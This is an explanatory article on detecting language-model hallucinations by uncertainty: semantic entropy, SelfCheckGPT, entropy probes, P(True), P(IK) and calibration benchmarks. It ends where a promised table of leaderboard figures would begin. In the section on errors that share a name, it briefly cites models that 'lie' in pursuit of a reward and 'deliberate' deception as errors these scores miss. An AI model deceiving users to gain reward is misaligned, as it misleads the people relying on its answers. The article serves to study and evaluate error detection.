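# Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection and the Confident Errors It Misses

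## Which errors is an uncertainty score meant to catch?

Uncertainty-based hallucination detection methods flag a language model's false statements by looking for signs that the model is unsure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Checking every claim against a trusted source is slow, and for some questions nobody at hand knows the answer. An uncertainty score needs no reference answer because it is based on how much the model's answers to the same question disagree, how low a probability the model gave its own words, or the confidence it states when a user asks. If the score shows enough uncertainty, the system using the model can withhold the answer, attach a warning or look the matter up.

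### From probabilities to answers

A language model assigns a probability to every text that might follow a given text, the prompt. It works in tokens, pieces of words that often run to three or four characters. At each step it produces a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer *s* to a prompt *x* is the product of the steps:

P(*s* | *x*) = P(*s*₁ | *x*) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *x*) × P(*s*₃ | *s*₁, *s*₂, *x*) × …

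For any question, there is a distribution over all the answers the model might give, and the user sees one draw from it. To sample an answer, the software picks the next token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. The random seed, a number that initializes the random number generator, determines which answer the user gets.

A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probability distribution before the model draws a token. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 turns them into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and 2 turns them into 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1.

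Agreement among sampled answers depends partly on the sampling temperature. Near temperature zero, a model repeats itself even when it has no information about the question, so researchers leave some randomness in. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*), sampled at temperature 1 and took one further answer at 0.1 as the model's best attempt. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They followed the developers' recommended temperatures, which were 1.0 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.6 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. A lower temperature raises agreement by itself, so 90% agreement may not mean the same thing for models sampled at different temperatures.

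When a model gives conflicting answers to the same question, it may not know the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. When a birthday appears in many texts, as Einstein's does, training concentrates probability on one date. For a little-known person, the data favour no date over the other 364, but the model has learned to answer such questions with a date, so the probability spreads out. Repeated sampling reveals this spread, whether or not the model feels doubt. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) define confidence by behaviour. A model is confident of an answer if it would probably give the same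 one again, and uncertain if it would probably give a conflicting one.

When a question has exactly one right answer, disagreement among a model's sampled answers guarantees that some are wrong. If the most common answer appears in 40% of draws, the right answer can appear in at most 40%, so at least 60% of the draws are wrong. If the same answer appears in every draw, this bound rises to 100% and gives no information about whether the answer is right. Trust in agreement therefore has to rest on experience that self-consistent answers are usually correct.

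### The errors that share a name

Farquhar and colleagues built their method around this asymmetry and limited their claims to one kind of hallucination, which they call confabulation: a fluent claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets KRAS G12C, a mutant protein in which the amino acid cysteine (C) has replaced glycine (G) at position 12. Under identical instructions, the model sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D. Getting that one letter wrong is a large mistake because drugs of this class bond to the mutant cysteine itself, according to the review article *KRAS*, and G12D has a different amino acid at that position. The United States regulator approved sotorasib in 2021 for adults whose lung cancer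 carries the G12C mutation.

Other errors look the same to a reader but have different causes. Farquhar and colleagues name consistent mistakes that a model learns from erroneous training data, such as common misconceptions; systematic failures of reasoning or generalization; and cases in which the model "lies" (their quotation marks) in pursuit of a reward. Sampling again with a new seed does not change these errors, because the false answer already has most of the probability. If the training text repeats a myth, a model can learn it in much the same way it learns Einstein's birthday.

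Their method is not meant to detect this second group. They write that it does not guarantee factuality because it does not help when outputs are systematically bad, and they repeat in the discussion that such confidently wrong answers need separate handling. Their Oxford research group was blunter in a companion blog post, OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which warns readers against relying on the score too much. The post lists what the score will not catch: wrong facts or styles of reasoning that training instilled, training that does not carry over to a new setting, and "deliberate" deception. According to the post, users gain moderate confidence that they have ruled out a careless error. So pointing out that such a score misses repeated errors does not refute the *Nature* paper, which already excludes them from its scope.

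The paper gives only indirect evidence that this scope covers most of the errors that occur. Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations a principal category of error because a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, which could in principle spot errors of any kind, did worse than their own score, which is suited only to arbitrary ones. A weak classifier would have produced the same result. They did not count the wrong answers by type. They also withheld the passages that accompany some of their question sets, partly to induce confabulations, because with the passages the models were too accurate to study. A model without its source text is likely to guess, and the proportion of guesses among its errors may be quite different in ordinary use.

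Errors with a systematic cause can also produce varying answers. Kalai and colleagues distinguish errors by cause, including arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn (such as birthdays), poor models, and false training data. Their example of a poor model is letter counting. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials; the right answer is 1. The error is partly systematic, because the model receives the word as tokens such as D/EEP/SEE/K and never as letters, but the wrong answer still varied, so a score based on disagreement could flag it. Such a score measures how much the answers vary, whatever the cause. It can also flag a correct answer. When the seed happens to yield G12C, the reply about sotorasib is right, but the question still looks uncertain.

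### Unsettled words

Papers use "confabulation" in incompatible ways. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues reserve the word for errors that persist under every rephrasing, instruction and sampling setting tried, without the model once expressing uncertainty. If any of those changes recovers the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". Yarin Gal also co-wrote the 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar and colleagues, which uses "confabulation" differently. The two senses are close to opposite but overlap, because Kim and colleagues ask whether the right answer ever appears, while Farquhar and colleagues ask whether the answer changes. The definitions sort three cases as follows.

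| Case | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sotorasib: G12D at first, G12C on another draw | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Birthday: a different wrong date on every attempt | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Misconception: the same false answer under every seed and phrasing | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

*ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of scientific errors, uses the word in a third sense, for fluent, plausible text with subtle factual inaccuracies, whether or not the text would change on a second attempt. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (April 2026) keeps the older sense, in which the answers are arbitrary or contradict one another across repeated generations.

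The meaning of "hallucination" also varies. Yona and colleagues use it to mean a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge does not count. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) likewise refer to confident, plausible falsehoods in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. But Kim and colleagues audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

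From here on, "hallucination" means any fluent statement that is false or unsupported, and "confabulation" has the same meaning as in the *Nature* paper. A "consistent error" is a wrong answer that the model repeats across its samples, even if the wording changes. A "confident error" is a wrong answer to which the score in use assigns high confidence, so the label depends on the score. For example, a model might wrongly answer G12D ten times out of ten but, when asked, state only 30% certainty. This consistent error is a confident error under a score based on agreement, but not under one based on the stated percentage.

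### Two ways to judge a score

A confidence score can be good in two different ways. It is calibrated if its values match how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers given a score of 80% are right. It discriminates if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the actual values are. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

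Take ten answers, five right and five wrong, and three invented scores for them.

| Score | Confidence in the five right answers | Confidence in the five wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 |

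Score A is perfectly calibrated but ranks answers badly. Three of the five answers scored 0.6 are right, as are two of the five scored 0.4. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 25 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 9 pairs and ties in 12. Ties count half, so the AUROC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60. In the extreme case that Yona and colleagues give, every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time gets a score of 0.6. That score is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish any answer from any other.

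Score B has the opposite problem. It ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but it gives every answer at least 90% confidence when only half are right. This is easier to fix. Given some answers already marked right or wrong, we can rescale the scores to match the observed accuracy, and rescaling that preserves their order leaves the AUROC unchanged. Rescaling cannot help score A, which gives right and wrong answers the same two values. Del and colleagues chose AUROC for a related reason. The confidence that models state in words or numbers is often poorly calibrated, and agreement among samples comes in coarse steps. With five samples, the most common answer's share can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

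Score C comes closest to showing the problem with repeated errors. Four of its five wrong answers have the lowest scores, as confabulations should, and the fifth has the highest, as a consistent error might. A system that answers only when the score exceeds 0.45 gives six answers, five of them right. With a threshold of 0.95, it gives one answer, which is wrong. The AUROC is a fairly good 0.80 at either threshold.

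In general, if a fraction *f* of a model's errors are scored as more certain than all its right answers, and the score ranks the remaining errors perfectly, the AUROC is 1 − *f*. If those errors only tie with the right answers, as happens when every sample agrees in both cases, it is 1 − *f*/2. An AUROC of 0.8 could therefore come from a score that catches every confabulation and no consistent errors, or from one that is mediocre at catching both. Farquhar and colleagues tested their score against wrong answers of every kind, since the reference answers could only be used to mark answers right or wrong, and they note that their results include consistent errors, which the method is not suited to detect.

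Which errors a score based on a model's own uncertainty can reveal depends on how many of the model's mistakes resemble the one at 0.99, and on whether another signal from the same model would have placed that mistake lower.

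## How do repeated sampling and semantic entropy detect errors?

To score disagreement among sampled answers, a method must decide whether two answers state the same fact, which is the hard part. Two answers can state the same fact in different words, or differ by one letter and state different facts. The methods below differ mostly in how they compare answers, and many of their failures come from errors in that comparison.

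### Checking a passage against other passages

In *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), Manakul, Liusie and Gales tested the idea on biographical passages written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The software asks the model for several more passages from the same prompt, then scores each sentence of the original by how much the other passages contradict it. The method needs only the text, so it works with commercial models that don't return probabilities.

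One version measures contradiction with a natural language inference (NLI) model. This is a small language model that takes two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second (if the first is true, the second must be), contradicts it, or does neither. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark that reimplements 16 detectors, give the calculation for one sentence and *K* sampled passages:

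score(sentence) = (1/*K*) × Σₖ P(contradiction | passage *k*, sentence)

A passage's score is the highest score of any sentence in it. Suppose a model writes one sentence saying that a scientist was born in Leeds and another saying that she trained as a chemist. If five further passages give contradiction probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.92, 0.05 and 0.90 for the birthplace, the first sentence scores their average, 0.74. If all five passages also call her a chemist, the second sentence scores near 0, so the passage scores 0.74.

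A passage that never mentions the birthplace does not contradict it, so an invented detail that appears only in the original can score low. A second version instead finds the most similar sentence in each sampled passage and averages the similarities, so a detail with no counterpart looks suspicious. But this version may treat two sentences that differ only in a date as agreeing, because they can be very similar.

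### Semantic entropy, step by step

SelfCheckGPT scores a particular text, while semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used to detect confabulations, scores the question. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is 0 when one outcome has all the probability and rises as probability spreads over more outcomes.

Computing entropy over the exact wording of answers is misleading. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are different strings, so a model that always names Paris can have high entropy over strings. Farquhar and colleagues call this measure naive entropy. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, then measures the spread over the groups.

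They sampled ten answers at temperature 1, changing only the random seed. At each step, they kept at most the 50 most probable tokens, and only as many of those as they needed to reach a total probability of 0.9. As a result, if one token has a probability of 0.92 at the step that decides the answer, every sample will contain it, and the 8% alternative will never appear, however many answers the software draws.

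Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, which is called two-way entailment. The software attaches the question to each answer before checking, because "Paris" alone entails nothing about France. It then compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group, and an answer that matches none starts a new group. For sentence-length answers, the entailment check used GPT-3.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

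The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that express it, and semantic entropy (SE) is the entropy of those sums:

P(*c* | *x*) = Σ P(*s* | *x*), over all answers *s* in group *c*

SE(*x*) = − Σ P(*c* | *x*) ln P(*c* | *x*), over all groups *c*

Nobody can list every possible answer, so the estimate uses only the sampled ones and rescales the group probabilities to sum to 1. Before summing the probabilities in each group, the method replaces each answer's total log-probability with its average per token, because long sentences have tiny total probabilities even when the model is confident in the content. The paper describes this adjustment as successful in practice but with little theoretical justification.

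The discrete version is simpler. It ignores token probabilities and takes the share of sampled answers in each group as the probability of that group. It needs only text, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well. If ten answers split into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. Ten answers that agree give 0, and ten that all differ give ln 10, or 2.30. The score is 0.90 whichever of the three answers the user happens to see. SelfCheckGPT would separate them, since about 4 in 10 samples contradict the majority answer and 9 in 10 contradict the rarest one.

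Entropy can also rank questions differently from the share of the most common answer. A 5–5 split has lower entropy than the 6–3–1 split (0.69 versus 0.90), so it is less uncertain by this measure. But the most common answer has only 50% of the draws in the 5–5 split, compared with 60% in the 6–3–1 split.

Ten samples can miss an answer that the model sometimes gives. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, so that the true semantic entropy is 0.50. The chance that all ten samples give the first answer is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and the estimate is then 0. With five samples the chance rises to 33%. A model that scores 0 on a question may therefore give the same answer only usually, not always.

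### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions: trivia (TriviaQA), questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google queries (NQ-Open) and school arithmetic problems (SVAMP). They ran six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 marked each model's best answer right or wrong against a reference. The average AUROCs over the 30 pairs of model and question set were as follows.

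| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

Most of semantic entropy's gain over naive entropy, which uses the same ten samples, comes from grouping answers by meaning. Its AUROC also stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. The paper's examples show what the grouping adds. The protein STARD10 transports lipids, but when asked what it does, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B variously said that it regulates the cell's skeleton, the exchange of DNA between chromosomes, and the breakdown of lipids. Both entropies were high. When asked which sector of construction refineries belong to, the same model gave one answer in several wordings, and only naive entropy wrongly flagged it.

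The trained classifier did worse still when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions, as is usual once a system is in use. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training examples. P(True) improved with model size, and the authors suggested it might become more competitive for very capable models.

These results are from 2024 and come from models that were modest even then. In a later test by the same Oxford group, Llama-2-7B answered only 26% of TriviaQA questions correctly without the accompanying passages. Stronger models get more of these questions right, and their remaining errors may be of a different kind.

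### From answers to paragraphs

Two paragraphs about the same person may agree on some claims and differ on others. Regenerating each sentence does not help much, because the model may describe the person's family in one draw and their profession in the next. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turned each claim into questions. They had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere, and split the biographies into 150 factual claims. They checked the claims by hand and found that 45 were wrong.

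For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, without revealing the claim's specific facts. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, as briefly as possible. For each question, the software computed the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers and the original claim together, then averaged the six results.

GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer. If more than half of the answers to a question contained words such as "unknown" or "not available", the entropy was set to its maximum. In this setting, the score therefore partly measures whether the model declines to answer, as well as whether its answers disagree.

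The method had a higher AUROC than both P(True) adapted to the task and asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But P(True) was slightly more accurate on the remaining claims once the system had discarded the most doubtful 20%. The authors identify the question-writing step as the main source of error, since some questions don't address the claim's main point.

The procedure also takes a lot of computation. Six questions with three answers each make 18 answers per claim, or 2,700 for the 150 claims, before any entailment checks.

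### Where the grouping goes wrong

Two-way entailment separates answers that give different levels of detail. When asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the software put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation. Naive entropy classified this answer correctly because the wordings were almost identical. Farquhar and colleagues note that the difference between the day and the year probably does not matter for this question, and that grouping requires judgement about context.

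The same software was less strict with the refineries. It grouped a sampled answer that placed them in the "industrial" sector with another that placed them in the "heavy industrial" sector, although the second is more specific in much the same way as the full date. The rule requires each answer to entail the other, but in practice the grouping depends on what the entailment model outputs for a given pair.

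Splitting one meaning into two clusters raises the entropy and produces false alarms, while merging two meanings into one lowers it and hides errors. For example, if the entailment model treated KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D as the same target, the entropy for the sotorasib question would be low even if the sampled answers often switched between them.

For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues switched to DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained for entailment, and relaxed the rule so that two answers counted as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. "1998" and "1 October 1998" would then probably count as the same answer. So would "a scientist" and "a chemist", though a user may want to distinguish them.

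### Cheaper estimates

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as answering the question, because the system has to generate five to ten extra answers. Grouping the answers by meaning also requires comparing them. Ten answers need 9 comparisons if they all agree, since each new answer has only one group to check against, and 45 if they all differ. Each comparison runs in both directions.

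Generating the samples takes up most of the running time of semantic entropy. Li and colleagues timed the detectors on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, with five extra samples per question. Semantic entropy took about 444 seconds per 100 questions. A score that uses the same five samples without grouping them took 435 seconds, and a score computed from the token probabilities of the answer already given took 4.5 seconds.

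Kossen and colleagues replaced the sampling with a probe. For a set of training questions, they computed the discrete semantic entropy from ten samples and labelled each question "high" or "low". They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the label from the model's internal activations while it produced a single answer. No one has to mark answers right or wrong, because the labels come from the model's own samples. Once trained, the probe needs no extra generations. It also worked, slightly less well, on activations from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

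The probe predicted whether semantic entropy was high with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and task. The highest scores are partly an artefact of BioASQ, which contains many yes-or-no questions. These have low entropy because their answers have few possible meanings, so a probe can do well just by recognizing the type of question. A test on TriviaQA is more convincing. Giving Llama-2-7B the passages that go with the questions raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training had included no questions with passages.

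On familiar kinds of question, the probe detected errors about as well as one trained directly on right and wrong answers. On unfamiliar tasks, it outperformed that second probe by 2 to 10 AUROC points, depending on the model. It still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. Because it is trained to predict semantic entropy, it should also give low scores to the repeated errors that semantic entropy misses.

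Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, kept the sampling but got more out of each sample. Counting answers treats an alternative that has not appeared yet as impossible. The three Spotify researchers instead start with a prior belief about how the probability might be divided among the possible meanings and update it with each sample. If *a*ⱼ is the number of answers with meaning *j* plus a small constant α from the prior, and *A* is the sum of all the *a*ⱼ, the expected entropy is

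E[SE] = ψ(*A* + 1) − Σⱼ (*a*ⱼ/*A*) ψ(*a*ⱼ + 1),

where ψ is the digamma function, a smooth relative of the logarithm. Take a question with two possible meanings and α = 1, which treats every division of probability between them as equally likely at the start. After two answers that agree, the estimate is 0.46. After ten that agree, it is 0.25. The counting method gives 0 in both cases.

The full method also uses the probabilities of the sampled answers to set a lower limit on the probability of each meaning. If the sampled wordings of one meaning have a combined probability of 0.95, all other meanings together have at most 0.05, and the estimated entropy falls. These probabilities also make a single sample informative. The method learns from 200 training questions how many different meanings to expect, and it stops sampling once its estimate is precise enough, so harder questions get more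 samples.

Ciosek and colleagues report that, in tests on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, they needed 59% as many samples on average to match the AUROC of the original counting method. The gain was largest with few samples. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B, their estimate reached an AUROC of 0.74 from two samples, compared with 0.67 for counting. With five samples, the two methods reached 0.76 and 0.73 on Llama-2-7B, and both reached 0.69 on Mistral Small.

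The experiment also shows that such comparisons can be fragile. It reportedly used the same procedure as Farquhar and colleagues to measure P(True), but on Llama-2-7B, P(True) scored between 0.44 and 0.47, worse than chance, whereas its average in the *Nature* paper was 0.698.

### How the methods rank in 2026

*OpenHalDet* compares detectors on the same answers, graded the same way, across 17 datasets that cover the usual short questions as well as summaries, reasoning, code, and requests that require a model to call a software tool. Li and colleagues drew five samples per question at temperature 1, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. The table gives the average AUROC for seven of the 16 detectors on the four models tested in full, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family.

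| Detector | Extra model output | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Five samples | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction | Five samples | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT, similarity | Five samples | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Entropy without grouping | Five samples | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Perplexity (token probabilities of the answer) | None | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
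| Model judges its own answer | One short reply | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| SAPLMA, a probe trained on marked answers | None | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy had the lowest average of the sampling-based detectors on each of the four models. It beat naive entropy by about ten points in the *Nature* paper, but here it trailed the ungrouped version by six to eight. The probe had the best average in the table on every model, but it was trained on marked answers from the same dataset it was tested on. In the *Nature* paper, trained classifiers performed worse when the questions changed. Li and colleagues also list a "semantic entropy probe", but they trained it to predict whether answers were marked right or wrong, so its results do not test the probe that Kossen and colleagues proposed.

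This mostly does not mean that the method fails on newer models, judging by a comparison with Ciosek and colleagues, who also ran Llama-3.2-3B with five samples. Their counting version scored 0.78 on TriviaQA, close to the 0.79 in *OpenHalDet*. On the arithmetic problems of SVAMP, it scored 0.86, compared with 0.53 in *OpenHalDet*.

The most likely reason is that the answers took different forms. Farquhar and colleagues' protocol, which Ciosek and colleagues followed closely, asks for brief answers. Li and colleagues told the models to reason step by step on arithmetic, so each sample was a worked solution. Two solutions can reach the same number through differently worded steps without entailing each other, so the grouping may count them as different meanings. On the same five samples, the contradiction version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.71, so the samples contained information that semantic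 entropy lost. The test set had only 140 problems, which makes the exact figures uncertain, but the gap between 0.86 and 0.53 is too large for the small test set alone to explain.

Li and colleagues also used a different entailment model, because the usual one would not run on their system, and weighted each sample by its sequence probability. They did not mention the per-token averaging that Farquhar and colleagues applied. If they did not average, long answers could get very uneven weights. For example, two worked solutions whose log-probabilities differ by 5 would be weighted about 150 to 1, so one sample would largely determine the entropy.

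Even these low averages may overstate how well some detectors work. The study chose the direction of each score using the test data, and none of its AUROCs is below 0.5. A score that ranks answers backwards therefore looks the same as a weak one that ranks them in the right direction.

*OpenHalDet* is therefore poor evidence about how well semantic entropy works on brief factual answers, which the method was designed for. It is better evidence that the method does not work on long answers without extra steps, such as extracting the final number or splitting the text into claims.

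Even on short questions, semantic entropy's performance depends heavily on the type of question. Across the four models and Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model tested on seven datasets, semantic entropy scored between 0.70 and 0.79 on TriviaQA but between 0.54 and 0.60 on TruthfulQA. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote TruthfulQA to measure how much models repeat common human falsehoods, and a model that has learned a falsehood may well give it in every sample. Li and colleagues did not check whether the wrong answers recurred, and the TruthfulQA test set is small, with 154 questions for Llama-3.2-3B. But the lower scores are what we would expect from Farquhar and colleagues' account of the method.

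For most uses, the practical alternative to sampling is to ask the model one extra question, in which it judges its own answer. This method beat every sampling-based detector in the table on both Qwen models, and on TriviaQA with Llama-3.3-70B it scored 0.86, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy. On Llama-3.2-3B it took about 174 seconds per 100 questions, less than half the time needed to draw five samples.

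## Can a model say how sure it is?

There are three ways to get a confidence estimate from the model itself. One is to ask it an extra question about whether its finished answer is correct, which worked better than repeated sampling on the two Qwen models. The model can also state its confidence as a number or phrase along with its answer, which researchers call verbalized confidence, or predict before answering whether it will get the question right.

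### Three requests that measure different things

Verbalized confidence is a model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, for example a number from 0 to 100. The model is prompted for this estimate along with the answer, and it generates both as text.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues defined the other two measures, P(True) and P(IK), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). To measure P(True), the model is shown a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the token for "True", so the model doesn't have to write a number. P(IK), short for "I know", is the estimated probability that the model will answer a question correctly when its answers are sampled at temperature 1. It doesn't require a proposed answer.

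The table shows what a perfect score would be in three cases, if the software drew 30 answers to each question.

| Case | Share of the most common answer | Perfect P(IK) | Perfect P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotorasib: 20 draws give G12C, 10 give G12D | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 for G12C, 0 for G12D |
| Misconception: all 30 draws give the same false answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Name a composite integer from 1 to 100", answered at random | About 0.1 | About 0.75 | 1 for a composite number, 0 for any other |

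In the second case, a perfect judge would catch an error that counting the samples misses. Kadavath and colleagues credit the third case to the researcher Owain Evans. About three quarters of the integers in that range are composite, so random guesses are usually right even though they rarely agree.

A model's stated confidence need not match how often it repeats its answer, because nothing in the procedure counts repetitions. The model writes the number as a continuation of text that already contains the answer. It could give three different birthdays in three attempts and state 95% confidence in each. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. They also cite evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer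 that appears as their own output than in the same answer from a user, so the stated number depends partly on who seems to have written the answer.

### What the 2022 experiments found

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, mostly studied base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed lettered options and the models answered with a letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened accuracy and calibration because the models avoided it.

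The models found it harder to judge their own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model gives that its answer is correct, was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it became reasonably calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than average. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as computer code. This method combines self-judgement with repeated sampling, but the model itself compares the samples. The models found their own answers harder to judge than those of smaller models, perhaps because a model's own mistakes look plausible to it.

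For P(IK), the researchers added an output to the model and trained the whole model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. They drew 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The table gives the 52-billion-parameter model's AUROC for separating questions it usually gets right from the rest.

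| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School word problems (GSM8K), in neither training set | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The ranking carried over to new tasks better than the calibration did. A model trained on trivia gave low scores to almost every story-completion question, including those it could answer. On the word problems, the model was mostly underconfident after training on trivia and overconfident after the broader training.

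In later work, P(True) has worked well on some models and failed on others, as the Llama results above show. Without special training, models often forecast their own accuracy poorly. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, which compared people with earlier chatbots, ChatGPT predicted that it would get 22.7 questions right on average, got 16.3, and afterwards estimated 22.9. The human participants predicted 18.0, got 15.5, and afterwards estimated 16.7. People's estimates became more accurate after they had answered the questions, but ChatGPT's did not.

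Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report a much harder test in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its forecasts ranked its successes above its failures with an AUROC of 0.71. That is far from reliable, but the model had already left out the problems it rated as hopeless, which would have been the easiest to rank.

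### How good are the stated numbers now?

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models 200 private multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and had them state a probability with every answer. They scored the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better. Picking at random and stating 25% scores 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and mostly stated either about 25% or above 80%.

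One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, got a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models. The models match this score partly because they know more answers, which the Brier score also rewards. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 (0.827 × 0.173) by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 by the same method. Varying confidence from question to question cut the volunteer's score by half and Gemini's by a little over a quarter.

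Results are much worse on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports accuracy and a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error based on each model's stated confidence. The software groups answers with similar stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and combines the gaps:

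RMS calibration error = √( Σ (share of answers in group *b*) × (confidence in *b* − accuracy in *b*)² )

The February and May 2026 versions of the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* listed Scale's figures for several models. The last column adds accuracy and calibration error.

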